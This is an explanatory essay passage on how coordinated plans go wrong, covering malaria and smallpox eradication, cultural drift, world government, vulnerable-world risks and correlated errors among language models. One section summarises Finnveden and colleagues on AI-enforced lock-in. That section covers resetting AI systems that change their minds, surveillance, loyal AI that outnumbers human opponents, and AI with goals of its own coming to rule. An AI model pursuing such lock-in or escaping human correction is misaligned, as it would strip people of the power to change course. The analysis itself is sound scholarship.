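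The campaign also came to substitute numerical limits for its real aim. The expert committee first advised a more intensive search for patients once cases fell to "manageable proportions". Managers wanted something more precise, so the committee gave them numbers, including a limit of 0.5 infections a year per 1,000 people, later lowered to 0.1. The committee told managers to consider local experience as well, but they soon treated meeting the limits as enough to move to the next phase. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria scientists, yet its monitoring system failed to react to four years of worsening figures from 1963 to 1967, and a major epidemic followed in 1968–69.

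By then the programme was short of money, because the United States had stopped contributing to the special account in 1963. The Assembly asked for a review in 1967. Two years later, it accepted that eradication was not feasible in some countries in the short term and that they should aim to control the disease instead. It kept eradication as the ultimate goal, which let governments admit that the method and timetable had failed without giving up on eradication. This may be why *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes the programme as suspended in 1969, while *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that the WHO never officially abandoned the goal.

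### What the malaria campaign gained and lost

*The Global Health System* credits the programme with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich. *A sticky situation* attributes most of the decline in malaria's range since 1900 either to the programme or to changes that happened at the same time, such as economic development. But most of the programme's gains were in places that already had working control programmes, as Nájera and colleagues point out.

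The damage to expertise lasted longer than the campaign. Because malaria seemed about to disappear, support for research shrank worldwide and few people trained to study the disease. One malaria scientist later wrote, "It took 10 years and a war to halt this tragic trend". The war was in Vietnam, where drug-resistant malaria led the US army to start a large research programme.

After 1969, UNICEF and other major donors moved their money from malaria to general health care. Foreign aid for malaria control was less than $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994. Serious epidemics broke out in the mid-1970s, especially in Turkey and the Indian subcontinent. The programme wasn't the only cause, because an economic crisis had cut budgets, oil shortages had made insecticides more expensive, and the weather was unusual.

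It is also hard to say what would have happened without the programme. Slow local control might have preserved more expertise but protected fewer people in the 1950s and 1960s. China offers a partial comparison, since it eliminated malaria from most of its territory by finding and treating cases through local health services, with spraying or other measures where outbreaks required them. Nájera and colleagues quote a description of this approach as "sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates". China benefited from departing from the global plan, although it had forced a uniform plan on its own farmers.

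### Why did smallpox eradication succeed?

The smallpox campaign shows that a worldwide health campaign can succeed. The last natural infection occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The WHO had also led the malaria programme, and much the same governments had approved it, so international coordination alone can't explain why the two campaigns' results differed.

Nájera and colleagues report that the planners of the intensified smallpox programme took the malaria failure into account. They gave countries principles and examples of methods instead of directives, and they fitted each national programme into the country's health system and culture. They treated continuing research as essential. Staff investigated outbreaks and clusters of cases before trying to trace every individual case, which concentrated their work where the disease was spreading.

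This is close to the arrangement the research on networks supports for hard problems. Countries shared a goal but could try different ways of reaching it. A country with a better method could show the others that it worked, and the programme could adopt it without admitting failure.

However, smallpox was a much easier target. One vaccination gave years of protection, the virus had no animal host, and patients had a visible rash. People can carry malaria parasites without symptoms, and the parasites can become resistant to drugs and the mosquitoes to insecticides. With the tools of the 1960s, eliminating malaria from Africa was probably impossible, however the programme was managed. A more flexible malaria programme would have noticed this sooner and kept its scientists, but it would not have matched the success against smallpox.

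### Three failures can't show how often coordination fails

This comparison includes the Great Leap Forward, the gold standard and the malaria programme because they went wrong, so it can't show how often coordinated plans go wrong. If governments had carried out 200 large joint plans, a writer could find three disasters among them whether ten had failed or a hundred.

To estimate how often coordinated plans fail, someone would need to list the plans before looking at their results. The list would include smallpox eradication, many technical standards that work so well that hardly anyone thinks about them, and the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A fair test would compare these plans with cases where governments faced similar problems and did not coordinate, as when they raised tariffs in the 1930s. Nobody seems to have made such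 a list, and it would be hard to agree on what counts as one plan or as a failure.

One statistic avoids part of the problem because it covers a century of famines. Meng and colleagues report that about seventy million people died of famine in the twentieth century, more than 60% of them in centrally planned economies. This is weaker evidence against central planning of food than it may appear, because it depends heavily on one event. The Chinese famine alone accounts for between 24% and 64% of those deaths, depending on which death toll is right. Interpreting the statistic also requires knowing how many poor people lived under each system. Still, the pattern fits Sah's argument that centralised authority produces more extreme outcomes.

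The comparisons within each case are more reliable than the choice of cases. Meng and colleagues included provinces with high and low death rates, and years with and without famine. Eichengreen and Sachs included every Western European economy with comparable data, whether or not it had recovered. These studies are good evidence of how a shared mistake caused harm, but they can't show how common such mistakes are.

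### None of the mistakes lasted for good

All three errors eventually ended. The Chinese government began to respond about a year after Peng's warning, France left gold about five years after Britain, and the Assembly changed course on malaria 14 years after delegates first objected. This is some evidence that mistaken plans don't usually last forever, even when they are tightly coordinated. China's dictatorship had silenced its critics, but it still responded when the harm became large enough.

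Policy changed fastest in the most centralised case. Once China's leaders accepted that there was a famine, they could change policy across the whole country, whereas each government on the gold standard had to be persuaded separately. This counts in favour of central authority. But the reversal came far too late for most of the victims, who died in the year between the warning and the response.

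People outside the plan also helped to end or expose each error. China could buy grain from countries that had not copied its policies, which would have been impossible if a world government had made the same mistake everywhere at once. Countries on the gold standard could see how those that had left it were faring, and the malaria campaign had critics who had gained their knowledge before it began.

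Even if these three cases were a random sample, the fact that all three errors ended would be weak evidence that such errors are rarely permanent. If a third of them became permanent, three out of three would still end about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The sample is also not random, because historians can only list errors that somebody has recognised, which leaves out any that everyone still believes. Errors can also last far longer than these three did. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years with no world authority to make them do it.

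In all three cases, people also agreed about what counted as a bad result. Chinese leaders did not want a famine, finance ministers did not want idle factories, and nobody wanted malaria to return. So these cases don't show that people would also abandon a plan that served a mistaken value.

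## Would a world without rivals correct its mistakes?

Outsiders helped end or expose all three of those mistakes. A world with a single government, or with one set of values among everyone in power, would have no outsiders. Several writers think such a world would therefore keep its mistakes much longer, and some think it could keep them permanently.

### Did division help Europe?

In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming emperors sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He as far as East Africa. The court ended the voyages after 1433, and no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Fifty years later, Christopher Columbus asked the king of Portugal to pay for a voyage west to Asia. The king refused because his experts thought, correctly, that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance. Spain's rulers also turned him down before changing their minds in 1492. Because Europe had several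 courts, a project that most experts correctly thought unsound still found a backer, and it began lasting contact between Europe and the Americas.

Walter Scheidel, a historian of Rome, argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's lasting political division made modern economic growth possible. After the western Roman empire fell, nobody again ruled most of Europe for long, whereas Chinese dynasties repeatedly reunited their country. Europe's competing rulers risked falling behind if they suppressed useful changes, and merchants and thinkers who met resistance in one state could try another.

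The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's political division worked because scholars wrote to one another across borders, in a network they called the Republic of Letters. An author who fled his own country therefore kept his readers. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and John Locke took refuge in the Dutch Republic. If Mokyr is right, Europe gained from sharing ideas widely while keeping power divided.

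Division also did great harm. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands, and the rivalry that helped Columbus get funding also drove European states to conquer much of the world. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), the economists Ko, Koyama and Sng argue that unity let China tax its people less, so its population grew faster in peacetime, but also left it more exposed to occasional disasters. This fits Sah's view that centralised authority makes outcomes vary more.

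The main criticism is that many divided regions never industrialised. India was divided for much of its history, and Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until well into the eighteenth century. In his view, Britain pulled ahead largely because it had conveniently located coal and could draw on the land of the Americas.

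A comparison of two regions can't settle this dispute. At most, it suggests that division helps when other conditions are right. It better supports the narrower claim that a ruler without rivals can stop a line of work for everyone. Such a ruler can do lasting harm by being wrong about just one important project, even if he isn't hostile to new ideas in general.

### Can a whole culture drift off course?

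Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that the people who run different governments may think alike. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution. People copy one another's habits and norms, groups with harmful norms shrink or disappear, and groups with better ones take their place. This process works only if cultures vary enough and selection between them is strong enough, compared with how fast their surroundings change and how fast the cultures change for reasons unrelated to selection. He thinks all of these conditions have worsened.

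| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One dominant culture shared by the world's elites |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed failing cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
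| Change for unrelated reasons | Peasants were reluctant to change their ways | People admire activists who push for large changes |

Hanson excludes technology and business methods from this argument, because a firm can try a new method alone and drop it if it fails. He is concerned with norms that people enforce on one another, so that hardly anyone can test an alternative. His main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates. If the fall continues, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would take over within a few centuries.

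The projection depends on growth rates staying the same for centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish today. If their number doubled every twenty years, as Hanson says it has, they would reach eight billion in about 290 years. If it doubled every forty years, they would need about 570 years, which leaves even more time for growth rates to change.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, asks for whom cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and only people who value liberal societies have lost anything. Hanson replied in the comments that this was his point. He said people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement, and people today should want to prevent the replacement of their own. He added that because today's culture is so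 global, its fall would do widespread damage.

The reply is fair, but it shows that a maladaptive norm differs from a mistaken goal. A norm is adaptive if the people who follow it survive and multiply. A couple who have one child instead of six may still be happy with that choice after a lifetime of reflection. Hanson answers that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else it cares about. That gives people a reason to keep their numbers up, but it doesn't make selection a good test of their other values. Selection would favour a cruel norm over a kind one if the cruel one produced more children.

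Readers of the post also doubted the forecast, suggesting that populations may settle at a lower level and that the Amish may become more liberal as they grow. One reader questioned whether a smaller population would really stop innovating, and Hanson answered that the best models and data predict less innovation. The claim of a world monoculture is also open to question. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev of surveys since 1981, found that countries had moved further apart on many values, especially tolerance. Hanson could reply that he means elites, who may agree with one another more than their populations do. The Generalist's interview with him, *Modern Meditations* (2025), lists the world monoculture among its main points and calls it a historical anomaly.

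Hanson admits that even if he is right, he has no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into insular groups would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection but cause terrible suffering. His point about evidence is more useful. If the whole world follows one culture's norms, people have no other culture to compare it with.

### What brings totalitarian states to an end?

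The main totalitarian states of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's regime lost a war after twelve years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason University, asks whether this was luck. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian states have trouble with succession, and that they change course when a leader dies and the next one believes less in the ideology.

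If a regime keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, it falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn from abroad, some of them lose faith. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) reports Caplan's view that this loss of faith happened among Soviet party members, who could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no better-off neighbours for its officials to envy. Caplan therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger. He thought the great technological danger was anything that helped to solve the problem of succession.

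The evidence for his account is mixed. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice with a free and much richer country just across the border. It did fall far behind, as Caplan would predict, but its nuclear weapons help protect it from the consequences. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, because most lose power before old age can remove them. But Stalin and Mao both held power until they died of natural causes, so the average may be a poor guide to the regimes that worried Caplan.

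The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also points out that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government by moving elsewhere. Emigration lets people escape a bad policy, and it is also a sign to those who stay that something is wrong. A government that loses its doctors to a neighbour learns of a problem that an election might not reveal, especially if most voters know little about policy. The Cato Institute expects a world government to make voter ignorance worse.

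Two of Caplan's readers argued about whether a good constitution could prevent all this. One thought that a world government was inevitable, so people should plan a democratic one with balanced powers instead of waiting for an empire. He added that a would-be despot in a united world couldn't use the usual excuse of a foreign enemy. The other replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects couldn't leave. The point about enemies is a good one, since many dictators have used foreign threats to justify emergency powers. But Stalin used domestic enemies for the same purpose, and a world government could too.

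In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Writing on Econlib, he called this a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also wrote that exaggerated fears of some other disaster could become the reason for creating a world government, which could then turn into a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. The investor Peter Thiel gave a religious version of this argument in a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, suggesting that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world.

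This could happen only if people feared something that seemed to need a world government. One of Caplan's readers noted that astronomers who worry about asteroids were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers. Controlling a weapon that anyone could build would take far more power. A danger's usefulness as a pretext is not evidence that the danger is exaggerated.

### A thousand chances to end everything

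A world government might also destroy itself and everyone with it. Hanson illustrates this with a person whose mood changes every month, and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, this person must get through about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. A government able to end civilisation would face a similar risk with each change of mood, and people presumably want civilisation to survive far more than a thousand of them.

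If the chance of disaster in each period is q and the periods are independent, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − q)ⁿ. A world has even odds of surviving 1,000 periods if q is about 0.07%, or one in 1,440. With the same q, its chance of surviving 10,000 periods is about one in a thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to any constant risk. *The Time of Perils* (2025) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk to humanity's future over the next century. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in six per century, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be about 84%. People who are hopeful about the distant future generally expect the risk to fall.

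Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on whether the periods are independent and equally risky. The table starts from a risk of 0.07% per period and varies how the risk behaves.

| How the risk behaves | Chance of surviving 1,000 periods | Chance of surviving 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| It is the same in every period, and the periods are independent | 50% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous moods are as common overall, but each lasts ten periods | 93% | 50% |
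| The government is equally likely to be perfectly safe or twice as dangerous | 62% | 50% |
| The risk halves every 100 periods | 87% | 87% |

Even in a long dangerous mood, the government can destroy the world only once. The total risk is lower in the third row than in the first because a perfectly safe government stays safe however long it lasts. In the fourth row, the total risk has a limit because almost all of it comes in the first few hundred periods. Independence is therefore the most pessimistic of these assumptions, and there is little reason to think it is true, since a government that has survived 500 dangerous years has probably learnt something about surviving the next 500.

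Linked periods can also make things worse by weakening safeguards that rely on delay. Suppose a constitution requires three votes, a year apart, before the government may do anything irreversible, and each vote has a 5% chance of going the wrong way. If the votes are independent, the chance that all three go wrong is about 0.01%. If a dangerous mood usually lasts for decades, the chance is close to 5%, and the delay provides almost no protection.

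The argument also applies to a divided world. If one power had a 0.07% chance of destroying the world in any period, the world would have a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 periods. With two such powers, that chance would fall to 25%. If ten independent states could each destroy only themselves, and each had a 50% chance of lasting that long, the chance that at least one survived would be 99.9%. As with mirror bacteria and maize, the better arrangement depends on whether one actor's mistake can harm everybody. A world government that disarmed quarrelling nuclear powers might reduce the risk even if it was sometimes dangerous itself.

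Hanson's mathematics applies even if nobody wishes to die. In 1856 and 1857, many of the Xhosa in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting crops because a prophecy promised that the dead would return with better herds. They expected to become rich, but tens of thousands of people starved. A minority doubted the prophecy and refused to take part. For a world government, q would have to include every irreversible mistake of this kind, which makes it harder to keep q below 0.07%.

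### How advanced AI could preserve a goal

Hanson thinks governments become less effective and less accountable as they grow, so a world government of any existing type would meet strong resistance and probably collapse. He used to take some comfort in this. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that futarchy, his own proposal for better government, could remove this protection. In a futarchy, people choose a measure of success and use prediction markets to choose the policies most likely to improve it. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents content might be very good at stopping rivals, and humanity could shrink towards extinction while remaining comfortable.

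Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI, they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They attribute the fall of past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. They think a world authority run by AI could remove all four causes.

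First, the authority would have to record its goal without losing any detail. Laws and scriptures record very little of what their authors thought, so later readers argue about how to apply them to new situations. An authority with AGI could store whole minds, either copies of human ones or AI systems that had learnt exactly what the founders wanted. It could then start one up and ask it about a case nobody had foreseen.

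Computers make small errors, but keeping several copies of the data nearly eliminates them. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. This is the jury theorem again, which assumes the errors are independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the authority would keep copies all over the Earth and eventually in space.

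Next, the authority needs AI systems that pursue the stored goal. Nobody knows how to guarantee this today, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that it would be easier for an authority with no rivals. Its systems would not need to be smarter than humans. It could check them with slow, expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from deploying systems faster and with less care. If the systems' values were slightly off, the founders might still prefer the systems to many generations of human successors.

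The systems must also keep the goal as they learn. Human values change with age, argument and social pressure, and learning might change an AI's values too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to an earlier, tested state. When a hard case comes up, the authority could start several fresh copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. Less experienced systems could supervise more experienced ones and watch them for signs that they have changed their minds.

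A majority vote among copies removes random drift, but it doesn't help if the same good argument persuades every copy. An authority that feared change could respond by keeping its systems away from such arguments. At the extreme, it could ban philosophical inquiry throughout its domain, or stop all technological and social change. Values that people would reject on reflection could then last because nobody was allowed to question them.

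Finally, the authority would have to defend itself. Supervolcanoes and asteroids threaten humans mainly because dust would block the sunlight for a few years, but an AI civilisation could run on other sources of energy. The authority could also build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered any human opponents. It would need only enough surveillance to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution, or leaving to settle space. The main remaining threats would be a more powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

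The argument depends on large assumptions. AGI has to exist, and people have to learn to align it, meaning to make it pursue the goals they intend. If people fail to align it, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with goals of their own. For the authority to last as long as they describe, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

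They are fairly sure that information could be preserved and disruption prevented, and less sure that AI systems could be kept loyal. They are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

The authority could plausibly ban inquiry without announcing a ban, by treating a change of mind as a malfunction. A system that has discovered a moral error may look the same to the authority as one that has been corrupted, since both now reject the founders' goal. An authority that resets both will be very stable, but it will be unable to learn that its founders were wrong.

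Such an authority could still correct mistakes in how it pursued its goal. If the goal were plentiful fish and its size rule were killing the breeding fish, competent AI systems would have reason to discover the problem. They would have no such reason if the problem were that the goal itself left out the deckhands' interests.

### When people want the wrong future

A world without rivals could fail to correct its mistakes even without a tyrant. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides permanent dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that a few people impose, and those that most people want. He calls the last kind desired dystopias. People in one might agree to give up technological progress for ever, leaving themselves defenceless against natural disasters. They might never recognise some serious injustice, or might replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines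 feel nothing. This is the clearest case of hypercoordination, because people in such a world would see nothing to correct.

Philosophers often expect reflection to prevent a lasting mistake, and it might. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that most people may reach similar ideas of what is good if they think for long enough, and that few people may want an institution they couldn't later change. But reflection takes time, and an early decision could end it.

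A divided world could also end up with fixed values. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several technologies could make this century's choices last. People who live indefinitely don't have to hand power to a generation that disagrees with them, and people who can edit their own preferences can make those preferences permanent. They might also choose the values of the beings they create. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values could stabilise by default, without any world government, once there were no major technologies left to invent. Rivals would still exist, but their values might be as fixed as a single authority's.

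A society with any fixed chance each year of settling permanently will eventually settle. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of settling within a thousand years is 63%. Hanson uses the same arithmetic. Rivalry changes the result only if it keeps reducing the yearly chance or keeps reopening what was settled.

### Mistakes that rivals can't correct

The arguments so far assume that a world with rivals survives its mistakes long enough to learn from them. Bostrom questions this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has no way to put a ball back.

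For example, physicists found that making a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large industry. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, anyone who wanted to destroy a city might have been able to. Even if only one person in a million would do so, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Other dangerous technologies would tempt states to attack, such as a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first.

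Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition of little preventive policing and little global governance. By devastation, he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. One remedy he discusses is surveillance good enough to stop anyone who starts building a weapon that could cause such devastation. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that critics present this as a cure-all that Bostrom recommends, when he only analyses it. The reader thought that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough against a biological threat of this kind.

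If a black ball exists, rival countries can't learn from one another's mistakes, because the first to make the fatal one brings disaster on them all. This is the unilateralist's curse on the largest scale, and it is the strongest reason to accept a world authority that might itself be wrong. Suppose that creating one would raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 5%, Caplan's estimate, to 10%, but would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should want the authority, and tyranny, unlike extinction, might end one day. Different guesses could easily reverse the answer.

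People may also underrate the everyday harm of having too little government. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argues that critics notice the harm governments do more than the harm of having none. He thinks the average person suffered more from the lack of a government in Somalia than from the worst of Stalin's rule in Soviet Russia. The comparison is debatable, given how many people Stalin's government killed, but the bias he describes is real. When a government causes a famine, historians can study the decisions that led to it, which makes that kind of harm easier to notice.

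Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, makes a different case for coordination. He describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. This is close to Alexander's Moloch. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

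Assadi thinks competition may be unusually weak today because the world is rich and technology changes quickly. If technology stops changing, the practices that compete best at that level of technology will have time to displace the rest. If population growth catches up with the economy, people will again live near subsistence, with little to spare for anything else. One of his more speculative examples is a world of digital minds that copy and modify themselves to do better work. In the worst case, which he takes from Bostrom, they would stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

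Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage, states could agree to avoid them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors. Suppose each of these has a 30% chance of happening if the ones before it fail. Then the chance that none of them happens is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If competition would inevitably determine the future without them, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least that high.

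Hanson and Assadi have similar ideas about selection but almost opposite worries. Hanson fears that selection has become too weak to correct cultures, while Assadi fears that it will become strong enough to override what people want. They could both be right, about different centuries. But Assadi's example of the farmers shows a weakness in the claim that rivals correct mistakes. Rivals punish a society for mistakes that make it poorer or weaker, but not for making its own people miserable if the misery helps it win. Competition may even force other societies to copy it.

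Assadi's second route needs no central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each day, every boat moved one spot along, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Assadi cites the global limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a similar success between states. The Cato Institute also holds that the world can solve its problems without a world government. This seems right for many problems, but Alanya's fishers could see one another's boats, and this kind of enforcement would probably be harder for laboratories, which are easier to hide.

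### An authority built to revise itself

A world authority could remain open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent both a black ball and a destructive race while leaving people free to change its goals. A divided world can't guarantee that freedom, because competition may take it away. On this view, some rules must be permanent to ensure that the rest can be changed. For similar reasons, proposals for international institutions to govern AI often include review procedures.

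The rulers of such an authority could also use the tools that protect its elections to avoid facing elections. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that building a flexible institution of this kind might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. A faction that controlled the supervisors and the loyal AI systems for one term could remove the approved sources of change, and nobody outside could restore them.

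An example shows how good the design would have to be. Suppose an open world government, one that its people can reform, has a 0.1% chance each year of closing itself to change, and a closed one has a 1% chance each year of reopening, helped by the outside examples and pressures that Caplan describes. A closed period then lasts 100 years on average, and in the long run the world is closed about 9% of the time. If the lack of rivals cuts the yearly chance of reopening to 0.01%, the average closed period rises to 10,000 years, and the world is closed about 91% of the time.

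To get back to 9%, the designers would have to cut the yearly chance of closure a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. That may be possible for people with better tools than any past constitution-makers had. But they would have to get it right on the first attempt, with no earlier world government to learn from.

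## Can AI make many decision-makers err together?

AI could make people err together without anyone intending it, whereas a world authority run by AI could only be created deliberately. Many firms and governments may consult the same models, and those models may learn from their users. AI agents may also settle on conventions of their own, or make and enforce deals that people find hard to leave.

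### Firms with the same adviser

Two firms can both do worse by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, much as a field of identical plants relies on one set of defences. Earlier warnings had mostly concerned sudden shocks, like the maize blight, but they showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

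In their model, two firms rank the same applicants, each using either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, choosing the highest-ranked applicant still available. To simplify, suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time. Otherwise she is ranked too low to get an offer. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

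| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring her, compared with 42% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance is lower because both firms miss her whenever the algorithm does, while two separate teams of recruiters have an 84% chance that at least one of them spots her.

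The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's gain from hiring falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. However, people may not notice a small, steady loss, because it causes no crisis.

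As more firms use the same algorithm, abandoning it becomes more attractive. If ten firms all use the algorithm in the example above, each has an 8% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant. A firm that went back to its own recruiters would have about a 17% chance, because it alone could find her when the algorithm had missed her. The firm therefore gains by leaving, unlike a skipper who loses money by changing nets alone. This kind of monoculture produces correlated errors without hypercoordination. It would come closer to hypercoordination if courts or insurers began to treat departing from the algorithm as negligence.

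### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Leaving a shared source helps only if the new source makes different mistakes. Firms can choose among language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from many developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different these models are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

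| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs agreed on the wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models of similar size, or from the same company, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but when two are both wrong, they are more likely to be wrong in the same way. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

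Comparing the models with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. The figures therefore don't show that models share more errors than human experts would.

Shared errors limit what a user can gain by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right only 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the shortfall, but a user without the answers can't be sure which model is best.

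Having one model check another, as many companies do, is also risky. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If twenty firms all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If the firms chose independently at random, the figure would be about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interview, about the same share as if only five or six firms had chosen independently at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the models' agreement is not necessarily all error.

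In another simulation, applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs tended to get firms they preferred more, because the favoured applicants had several offers. The firms did worst under this arrangement. They did best when each used a recent model from one of the main developers. These models shared more errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

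### Do models give everyone the same ideas?

People also ask models for ideas. Every fisheries ministry might ask a model how to rebuild a fish stock and follow the same suggestion. That suggestion may well be good, but if it is bad, no ministry will have tried anything else.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored each pair of answers for similarity, using software that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Identical texts score 1. For 79% of the requests, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, models from two developers began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

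Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which are only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these did.

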